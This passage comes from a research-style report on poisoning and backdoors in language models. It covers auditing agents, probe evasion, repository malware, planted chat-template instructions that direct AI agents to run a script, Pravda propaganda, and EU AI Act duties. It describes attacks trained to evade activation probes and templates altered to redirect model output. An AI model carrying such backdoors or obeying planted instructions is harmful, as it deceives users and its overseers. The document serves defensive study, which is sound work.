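A language model can do some of this repeated work. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the fine-tuning data and access to the model before and after training. The agent could read examples, query both models, run safety tests and write code, and it then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They were looking for customers who misuse a company's fine-tuning service, but the insurer would have the same materials for its own updates.

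The agent audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, 20 times each. The attacks included a backdoor, a dataset with 1% harmful examples, and training on number sequences from a misaligned model, as in subliminal learning. An ordinary content filter had passed all the datasets. The table shows the detection rate for several sets of tools.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
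|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, with safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data helped the agent much more than only questioning the models, because it could use the data to decide what to try. In one case it noticed a repeated marker in the training prompts, added the marker to harmful requests and found that the model complied. Summaries of the whole dataset helped it find the 1% of examples that were harmful. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect.

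The last row shows how much detection can fall when the false positive rate must be very low. With 100 audits of harmless jobs, a 1% rate means one false alarm. Avoiding it would have cut the number of detected attacks from about 90 out of 160 to 10. A simpler set of tools did much better with no false alarms, so the loss is avoidable. A further version, in which another agent reviewed ten separate audits, detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm using only the data and the models, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

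If the auditor detects 56.2% of poisoned updates and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the insurer in the example of 50 updates would have about a 20% chance of missing at least one poisoned update and a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Both estimates are rough. The 100 harmless audits covered only five models. Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent clean audits without an alarm. Some of the false alarms were partly right, because harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, so a newer model might do better.

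Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning. This is reasonable for a company that starts each job from its own released model, but it is a stronger assumption for the insurer's thirtieth update. An agent that compares only versions 29 and 30 may dismiss a behaviour that both share. Giving the agent the trusted original as well would be a simple improvement, though Egler and colleagues did not test this.

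### Monitoring live inputs

Some monitoring can continue between updates. A probe on the model's internal activations can check every live input, including any that contains the trigger, with little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

But an attacker who controls an update can also train the model to evade an existing probe. Shire and Kim tried to hide one category of harmful prompts at a time, and succeeded in three of five runs for one of the three categories. In those runs, the probe's detection rate for that category fell by at least ten percentage points, while neither the AUROC check nor the check based on $G$ raised an alarm. Testing the probe on a small private set of labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed each successful attack. Shire and Kim added this check after seeing the attacks and did not test it against an attacker who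 knew about it. Still, the result suggests that the insurer could benefit from running a few known bad inputs of each kind through its monitor after every update and checking the results for each kind separately.

Filters for triggered inputs use a related idea. *BadActs* (2024) looks for neurons whose activity differs between clean and triggered inputs and tries to remove the trigger's effect. The paper also tests attacks trained to make triggered inputs look normal inside the model. Across four kinds of backdoor in film-review classifiers, these attacks made the defence only moderately less effective. They brought overall activity much closer to normal, but some neurons still behaved differently on triggered inputs.

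A high detection rate may not be enough for a filter that checks every request. Suppose one caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At 10,000 requests a day, the insurer's staff would have to handle about 1,000 false alarms. The filter would be more useful if a flag led to a minor step, such as sending the request to a second model, than if it blocked the customer.

The second model would also have to recognise the harm. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which are separate models that check an agent's inputs or actions, and none reliably stopped the backdoor from leaking private data. Sending customer details to an outside address can be part of an agent's normal work, so whether it is harmful may depend on the rest of the task. The insurer could limit the damage without recognising the trigger by letting its assistant send data only to approved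 addresses, but an attacker might then choose a harmful action that the rules allow.

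## Observations from public repositories and deployed systems

Evidence about how often attackers poison models in practice has to come from public repositories and deployed systems. Reports of "malicious models" from these sources are common, but most concern ordinary malware attached to a model.

### Malicious code and learned behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. If an attacker adds malicious code to the model's files, loading the model can run that code on the user's computer. An attacker can also train a harmful behaviour into the weights, so that the model responds differently when a trigger appears, without running any malicious program.

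Attackers can hide code in many model files because these files use pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Most file scanners read the instructions without running them and look for functions that a model does not need, such as one that opens a command shell. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and cannot carry such code.

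File scanners cannot detect learned behaviour, so they cannot tell weights with a backdoor from weights without one. Converting a poisoned model from pickle to safetensors would remove any hidden code but keep the backdoor. If the outside firm's model passes a repository's scan, the insurer knows that the file is probably safe to open, but not how the model will treat claimants.

### What repository scans have found

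The software security company JFrog scanned new uploads to Hugging Face, the most widely used model repository, and found about 100 models with malicious code in their files. Its 2024 report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, is a much-cited early count of such models. The "backdoor" in the title means remote access to a computer, not planted behaviour in a model. Curry, in *Data poisoning attacks*, nevertheless presented the discovery as an example of data poisoning.

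Even with access to the code, it was hard to tell who was responsible. One model opened a connection that would let someone else control the user's machine. JFrog suspected researchers, because the address belonged to a South Korean research network and a nearly identical model came with a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the attacker's server but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. It described all 100 payloads as harmful, but also wrote that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get code to run. It told reporters that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

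Later scans covered many more models. Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face as its partner, published figures in *4M Models Scanned* (2025). In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran newly uploaded models and recorded what each did to the computer. The security researcher Düzgün examined most of Hugging Face in late 2026, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

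| Scan | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | New uploads to Hugging Face | About 100 malicious models, 10 of them "truly malicious" |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious features |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 145,000 new models on three platforms | 41 malicious models, two of them real-world malware |
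| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious repositories |

The numbers do not form a trend because each scan counted something different. Protect AI flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose. Ali and Case counted only models that did something harmful when run. All 41 were on Hugging Face, about 1 in 2,600 of the models tested there. Düzgün's result is closer to 1 repository in 650,000. The tool released with that scan checks GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, so the scan may have missed malicious pickle files.

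False alarms are as much of a problem as the base-rate calculation suggested. When Ali and Case ran conventional scanners on 10,000 of the models, the scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed eight (1.4%). Their own system found five of the eight. In a separate test it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones, mostly because their code only did something harmless when it ran, such as printing a message. An analyst can at least settle a flag of this kind by reading the code, which isn't possible when the suspicious part is the weights.

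Running a model under observation would not reveal a learned backdoor either. The system watches for actions such as opening a network connection, and a model that writes a biased letter takes no such action. One of the two real malware samples contained no usable model. It was presented as a language model of about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes and held a single command that gave an attacker remote control. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days.

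Malware may also be in a separate script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model, with a loading script that installed password-stealing software. The copy topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), although someone probably inflated that number. A provider cannot simply refuse all loading scripts, because new types of model often need their own code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories that contained custom code.

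### Hidden instructions in a chat template

Düzgün's cases fall between malware and learned behaviour. In two repositories, the attackers hid a Windows program in the model file and altered the chat template, which formats a conversation as input for the model. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, the user still had to run the command. In the other three repositories, hidden instructions directed AI agents to download and run a script themselves.

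To a user, this looks much like a poisoned model, since the harm appears in the model's answers. But the instruction was in the template, where a person or a simple script can read it, and it can be removed without changing the weights. The program was in the files from mid-November, but the attackers did not change the template until 26 November, according to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. Someone who tested the model only once, before that date, would have seen normal answers. The insurer should therefore keep using the exact version it tested and treat any update from the supplier as a new component.

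### No confirmed case of poisoned weights

These scans looked for malicious code or hidden instructions in files, so they provide almost no evidence of how many models have poisoned weights. A brief search found no publicly confirmed case in which an attacker's poisoned weights or training data caused harm through a language model in real use, though one may exist. *Training Data Poisoning*, by the AI security company Lakera, refers to a spate of real-world cases. Confirming such a case would take evidence that someone deliberately altered the data or weights and that the alteration caused the deployed model's behaviour. ExecutiveGov's late-2026 overview of threats to US military AI relies on experiments and the Pravda network, and names no confirmed case of poisoned weights.

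PoisonGPT, often listed among such attacks, was a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, intended to publicise the risk. The company edited an open model to give a false answer on a chosen subject, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. This showed that an altered model could be published under a misleading name, but it is not evidence that an attacker has done so.

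### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year, according to a list compiled by Sadeghi. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people are not the main audience. The American Sunlight Project uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing meant to manipulate chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, it describes such manipulation as a "potential intent" of the network, and outsiders can't establish more than that.

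A false claim from the Pravda sites can reach a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. In training, the model learns the claim from its data and may repeat it without searching the web. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while answering and adds a Pravda page to the model's input, which the operator can prevent by blocking the site. Only the training route is data poisoning, because retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged.

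Press coverage has confused training data with retrieved data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its title, but quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

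The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

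All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, and none in response to widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute them to a "data void", a lack of good sources, rather than to manipulation. The evidence for data voids is good, but both explanations could be true. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would have the most success on those same subjects, and the researchers note that someone can create a data void on purpose.

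The study also provides little evidence about training. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had some other basis, such as another website, something the model had learned, or a guess. Asking the same questions with web search off would help distinguish these, because a false claim that disappears without search probably came from retrieval, while one that remains came from the model itself.

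To study the training route directly, DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, the latter being about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion items in one monthly crawl. A small share does not guarantee safety, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase, and thousands of articles on different subjects may have much less effect on any one answer.

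Text in the Common Crawl archive does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article to test whether it would continue with the original text. It did so for a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. The test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab could not test Pravda this way because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

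DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The model's ability to recite the RT article after its first sentence is good evidence that the training data included the article in some form, perhaps from another site, but it doesn't show that the model would assert the article's claims when answering a question. Churina and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model is more likely to assert a false claim if most of its training text on the subject is false.

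### DeepSeek-R1 and political terms

It can be hard to tell whether a harmful pattern is an attack, even when anyone can download the weights. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests by the US security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights from a Chinese laboratory. The testers ran the model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

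They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. One version told the model that it was writing code for a financial institution based in Tibet. Such details had no bearing on the tasks. With five attempts at each combination, this made

$$50\times121\times5=30{,}250$$

answers per model. Another language model then scored the security of each answer.

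DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

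The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers and about 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps could appear among 120 comparisons with the baseline even if there were no real effect. CrowdStrike reports that several terms had statistically significant effects, but does not give the tests or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The terms it names are all politically sensitive in China, which makes the pattern more convincing than the single figure.

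On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike does not say whether the model's errors were equally common with and without the political terms. If the model was slightly more likely to label code as vulnerable when it mentioned Uyghurs, this could account for part of the gap.

If the effect is real, it resembles a backdoor with a topic as its trigger, but it would be a weak one, with an attack success rate of 27% and a false trigger rate of 19%. This does not rule out intent, because an attacker might prefer a weak effect that nobody notices. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values",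 and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* implies a deliberate act, which the tests do not establish.

The training data could help show whether the behaviour was planted or accidental. Insecure programs paired with these political terms would be strong evidence that it was planted, but outsiders do not have that data. Results for other disliked groups would be a clue that is easier to obtain. The prompts included one about the Islamic State. If that prompt also made the code less secure, the accidental explanation would be more plausible, but CrowdStrike does not report that result.

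The pattern matters to a provider whatever its cause, because it can spread to other components. DeepSeek made a smaller model by training a version of Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and that model often showed the biases more strongly. The insurer could look for something similar by giving its assistant the same claim several times, changing only the claimant's name or town.

### Why there are so few known cases

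The lack of confirmed cases could mean that few people poison models, that defenders fail to notice, or that victims notice and keep quiet.

There is some reason to think that poisoning attacks are rare, at least among ordinary criminals. Malware in a model file can steal passwords as soon as someone opens it, whereas a backdoor in the weights is useful only if a provider builds the component into a product and the attacker can then supply the trigger or profit from the altered behaviour. This argument applies less to governments, or to anyone with a stake in a particular system's decisions.

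How much the silence proves depends on how likely discovery is. Suppose that $K$ poisoned models are in use and that each has an independent chance $q$ of leading to a publicly confirmed case. The chance of no known cases is

$$(1-q)^K .$$

If each poisoned model has a probability $q$ of becoming publicly known, and $q$ is 10%, the chance of hearing about none of 100 poisoned models is about 1 in 38,000. If $q$ is 1%, the chance is 37%. In general, the absence of known cases rules out more than about $3/q$ poisoned models with 95% confidence, which is 30 models when $q$ is 10% and 300 when it is 1%. Nobody seems to have measured $q$, but it is probably low, because the detectors in earlier sections missed many backdoors and are rarely run on public models.

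Researchers could partly estimate how often backdoored models go unnoticed by uploading models with harmless backdoors, with the repository's agreement, and counting how many anyone finds. JFrog did something similar for malicious code when it uploaded a test model that Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag. If outsiders found most of the planted backdoors but no real ones, attacks would probably be rare. If they found hardly any of the planted ones, poor detection would remain a likely explanation for the lack of real finds. Researchers could also rescan old models with better detectors. Any backdoors they found in models that people had used for years would be ones that defenders had missed.

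Neither test would reveal cases that victims had not disclosed. To find those cases, a regulator or an industry group would have to collect confidential reports and compare them with the public record. Even confidential reports would leave out attacks that a provider had mistaken for ordinary faults. If the insurer's assistant began to treat one group of claimants badly, its staff would probably blame biased records and retrain the model. If they then deleted the old weights and data, no one could later check whether an attack had caused the problem.

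## Provenance records, legal duties and surveys of practice

Records can help establish who made a model, what they trained it on, and whether the file now in use is the one that was tested. A behaviour test can't establish any of these, because it shows only how the model answered certain inputs at the time of the test. A provider that also keeps its old weights and data can investigate a suspected attack years later.

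### Four records for one downloaded model

Suppose the insurer starts by checking the hash of the model it has just downloaded from the outside firm. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one weight produces a very different result. If the insurer's result matches the hash the firm published, the file almost certainly wasn't damaged or replaced on the way. But if the firm posts the hash on the download page, an intruder who takes over its account can replace both the model and the hash. The check also can't detect a backdoor that the firm itself trained into the model, because the published hash will match the poisoned file.

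Hashes remain useful after the download. *Development-time threats*, part of a security guide from the non-profit organisation OWASP, recommends recording checksums of the approved weights after training and comparing them before deployment and at every update. This would reveal any changes to the weights in the insurer's storage. The insurer should also hash the other files that come with the model. In the Hugging Face case described earlier, a hash of the complete download would have changed on the day the attackers altered the chat template.

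The second check is a digital signature. The firm keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes the file's hash $h$ and signs it, and the insurer verifies the result:

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}(h),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{\text{public}}(h,s)=\text{true}.$$

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key approved this exact file. An intruder who controls only the download page cannot produce one. But the insurer must already know the right public key. The company behind PoisonGPT could have validly signed its altered model with its own key. Only checking the signature against the original developer's key would have exposed the misleading name. Like the hash, a signature doesn't show how the firm trained the model.

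A component inventory lists everything in the system: the base model and its version, any adapters and reward models, the datasets and the software libraries. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem with a component. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a base model, the insurer can look up which of its products contain that model. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises providers to inventory their data, models, tools and processes, along with the people who can change them. But a supplier's inventory contains only what the supplier declares, so if the outside firm merged in an adapter from an unknown source and left it off the list, the list would still look complete.

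The training-data record is the most informative of the four and probably the hardest to get from a supplier. It lists where each batch came from, when it arrived, which person or model wrote it and which filters it passed. If a contributor later turns out to be malicious, the insurer can remove everything that person supplied, including examples that look harmless. For examples that a teacher model recorded on live websites, the record should name both the teacher and the pages it visited, because Boisvert and colleagues' attack worked through those pages.

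In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued guidance on AI data security that recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and signatures to detect changes. These measures do not establish that the data was clean when it was recorded, or that the firm trained on the data it declared. An audit of the training steps, like the one Seddik and colleagues proposed, could partly check whether the firm used the declared data.

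The insurer can link the records of its monthly updates. Let $D_t$ be the data for month $t$, $R_t$ the training settings, $W_t$ the resulting weights and $H$ the hash function. Each month's entry is

$$c_t=H\big(c_{t-1}\,\|\,H(D_t)\,\|\,H(R_t)\,\|\,H(W_t)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining the values end to end. If an outside auditor holds the entry for month 50, nobody can rewrite the record for month 12 without a mismatch, because every later entry depends on it. The insurer must still store the data and weights themselves, since a hash can confirm an old file but not recreate it.

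### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of this work for high-risk systems, but the insurer's assistant may not be one. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, and a tool that only helps staff draft letters about claims could fall outside that list.

Paragraph 5 of the article, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, deals with poisoning. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including what the Act calls data poisoning, which targets the training data set, and model poisoning, which targets "pre-trained components used in training".

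The duty therefore covers poisoned pre-trained components as well as poisoned data, and it explicitly includes detection. It doesn't specify a detection rate, a false positive rate or which backdoors to look for. Measures are required only "where appropriate", and solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, so providers have to argue which checks their systems need. This flexibility is sensible because detectors are so unreliable, but it makes it hard to tell when a provider has done too little.

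The wording leaves unclear whether an outside firm that poisons its own model is an "unauthorised third party" when the insurer invited it to supply that model. It probably is, since nobody authorised the backdoor, and AESIA applies the phrase even to a provider's own staff when they act outside their role. It is also unclear whether the duty applies when an insurer uses a downloaded model without training it further. Read literally, the model would not be a component "used in training", though it would be odd if skipping a training run removed the duty.

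Two other paragraphs matter for systems that change after release. Paragraph 1 requires consistent performance and an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn and requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a feedback loop would arise if the assistant drafted harsh letters to one group of claimants, staff sent them, and the letters entered the next month's fine-tuning data. Paragraph 4 applies whether or not an attacker started the loop, but false conversations that a claimant slips into the data come under paragraph 5.

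Article 15 does not specify how often to test. But according to the trade publication AI News, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a separate European standard on baseline security, treats a major update such as retraining on new data as a new version that needs renewed security testing. Under that rule, the insurer could not treat its thirtieth update as routine maintenance. The standard also requires operators to check their logs for gradual changes in behaviour.

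### When the duties start

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the start dates for Article 15. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of EU product-safety law. The regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

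Systems already on the market are treated more leniently. If the insurer launched a high-risk assistant in November 2027, the duties would apply only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The provision does not define a significant change or specify whether routine fine-tuning counts. Fifty monthly updates could together make the assistant a very different model, even if no single update looked like a redesign.

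The amendment also makes breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. In the original Act, that paragraph requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. This could help an insurer obtain the outside firm's training-data record. The law firm Steptoe reports that providers must still monitor their systems after release, and that the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

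### The draft standard prEN 18282

prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, a May 2026 draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is meant to turn Article 15(5) into concrete steps. Under the draft, the provider first describes the system and its surroundings, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. Data poisoning and model poisoning each have separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Further clauses cover "poisoning resistance testing", the events in a system's life that call for new tests, and acceptance criteria.

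The definitions settle some of the doubts about Article 15. Model poisoning includes manipulation of pre-trained components as well as of a model's parameters, architecture or training process, so tampering with a downloaded model counts even if the provider never trains it. Malicious code that runs when someone loads a model is defined separately, which should discourage providers from presenting a malware scan as a test for backdoors. The definition of data poisoning is broader than in most research. It includes data the system retrieves while answering, so it would cover a propaganda page that a chatbot finds through web search.

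One of the draft's principles is that techniques are not equally mature for every kind of system, and that a provider may use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation. Another is that the measures cannot guarantee protection against all attacks. An insurer could reasonably cite the first principle to explain why it did not search a large model for unknown triggers. A careless provider could give the same explanation, so the principle's effect depends heavily on how strictly assessors review the justification.

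The acceptance criteria will matter most. They could require a minimum detection rate on a specified set of poisoned models, or only proof that the provider ran some test and recorded the result. Outsiders must buy the full text to find out, since the free preview ends before the requirements and the full text costs at least €149.80, according to the draft's page from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

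CEN-CENELEC held the public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and a formal vote still has to follow. The listed publication date is 12 January 2027. Even after publication, following the standard would create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal had cited it. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

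### What official guidance recommends in the meantime

Until the standard is final, AESIA's guide is a useful example of what a regulator might expect. It is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the 2026 amendment. For poisoned data, the guide recommends keeping every source under version control, checking for shifts in the data's distribution, and removing outliers after investigating them. It also names two methods specific to machine learning.

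One is STRIP, in which the defender alters an input in several ways and watches how much the model's answers vary. A picture with a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label while other pictures change theirs. The other is RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", which measures whether a batch of examples makes the model less accurate. With $D$ for the existing data, $B$ for the new batch and $\tau$ for the largest acceptable loss, the defender rejects the batch if

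$$\mathrm{Acc}(D)-\mathrm{Acc}(D\cup B)>\tau.$$

RONI is suited to detecting poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, but it is a poor test for backdoors because attackers try to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. If the insurer's assistant scored 91.0% without a poisoned batch and 90.9% with it, the batch would pass under any reasonable $\tau$.

The guide also suggests adding altered copies of examples to a small dataset to make it more resistant to poisoning. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments give little support for this, because extra clean data hardly helped.

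Its advice on backdoors in a finished model is weaker still. It recommends analysing the program code, both at rest and while running, and penetration tests in which testers try to fool the model, reconstruct its training data or copy it. These are worthwhile security checks, but none of them involves searching the weights for a hidden trigger or comparing the model with its base, so a provider could do them all well and still have almost no chance of finding a sleeper agent.

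### Measures outside the model

Under the EU AI Act, a provider may not need to prove that its model is free of poisoning. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not directly to the model inside it. A system could therefore comply despite the limits of model-level security if other measures dealt with the risks effectively. The report analysed the proposed Act, but Article 15 of the final text still places its duties on systems.

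This argument is persuasive where the harm can only happen through something the provider controls. Suppose the assistant can approve up to 20 payments a day without a person's agreement, each of £1,000 or less. A backdoor that approved fraudulent claims could then cost no more than £20,000 a day, whatever its trigger, and no scanner can guarantee a limit like that.

Wrongful refusals are harder to contain because there is no payment to cap. The insurer could have staff review a random sample of decisions. If a backdoor affected ten of the assistant's 10,000 monthly decisions, reviewing 5% would give staff about a 40% chance of seeing at least one affected decision. They might still not recognise it as wrong if the refusal came with a plausible explanation.

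The JRC accepts that measures outside the model will not always be enough, and warns that some high-risk systems using emerging technology may be unable to comply at all. The draft standard is more lenient because it lets providers justify alternatives when they cannot apply a technique. The two positions could conflict when no available measure, inside or outside the model, reduces a serious risk enough. In that case, the provider should not release the system, however well it has documented the difficulty.

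### How much organisations actually test

Reliable figures on how many organisations carry out these checks are hard to find. AESIA's guide describes a provider with quarterly internal reviews and a yearly external audit, but the provider is fictional, so the example is not evidence of common practice.

Survey answers about backdoors would need careful reading because the word can mean behaviour trained into a model or, as JFrog used it, remote access to a computer. In a hypothetical survey of 200 providers, ten test weights for planted behaviour and another 76 only scan their files for malware. All 86 could answer yes to "Do you check models for backdoors?", and the survey would then report 43% when the true figure for planted behaviour is 5%. A better question would ask which tool the provider last used, on which model, and whether it ran the tool again after the latest update.

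Who conducts the survey also matters. A company that sells scanners benefits from a finding that most organisations are unprotected, and the firms it recruits from its own contacts may pay more attention to security than others do. Research surveys can also have skewed samples, but readers can judge a survey if the researchers publish their questions and explain how they recruited people. Neither kind of survey measures how well organisations detect poisoning, because a provider may truthfully report that it tests every model while using a test that would miss most backdoors.

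### The duties compared with the evidence

Some of the five verbs in Article 15 are harder to satisfy than others. The table lists measures the insurer could document now and the questions those documents would leave open.

| Duty | What the insurer could document today | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Hashes, signatures, named data sources, limits on who can change data and weights | Whether the supplier's signed model was clean |
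| Detect | Data filters, scans, comparisons with the base model, tests before and after adaptation | What share of plausible backdoors these checks would catch |
| Respond | A procedure for withdrawing an update and restoring a trusted version | Whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary fault |
| Resolve | Retraining without the suspect data, and new tests with any known trigger | Whether the model still contains a backdoor nobody has found |
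| Control | Payment limits, approved addresses, human review | Harm that looks like a normal decision |

The largest gap is in detection. No generally accepted test can show that a language model is free of unknown backdoors, and the theoretical results give reason to doubt that a fully general one is possible. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but the paragraph on benchmarks does not mention cybersecurity.

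The insurer can still document its detection work in a way that another expert could check. A useful entry would name the scanner and its version, the model's hash, the kinds of backdoor on which researchers had tested the scanner, and its results on clean models. It would also list what the scan did not cover, such as triggers based on a topic or poisoning that appears only after fine-tuning. Without these details, an entry such as "scanned for backdoors, none found" would be nearly worthless. If someone later published a better detector, the insurer could use the detailed entries to decide which stored models to scan first.
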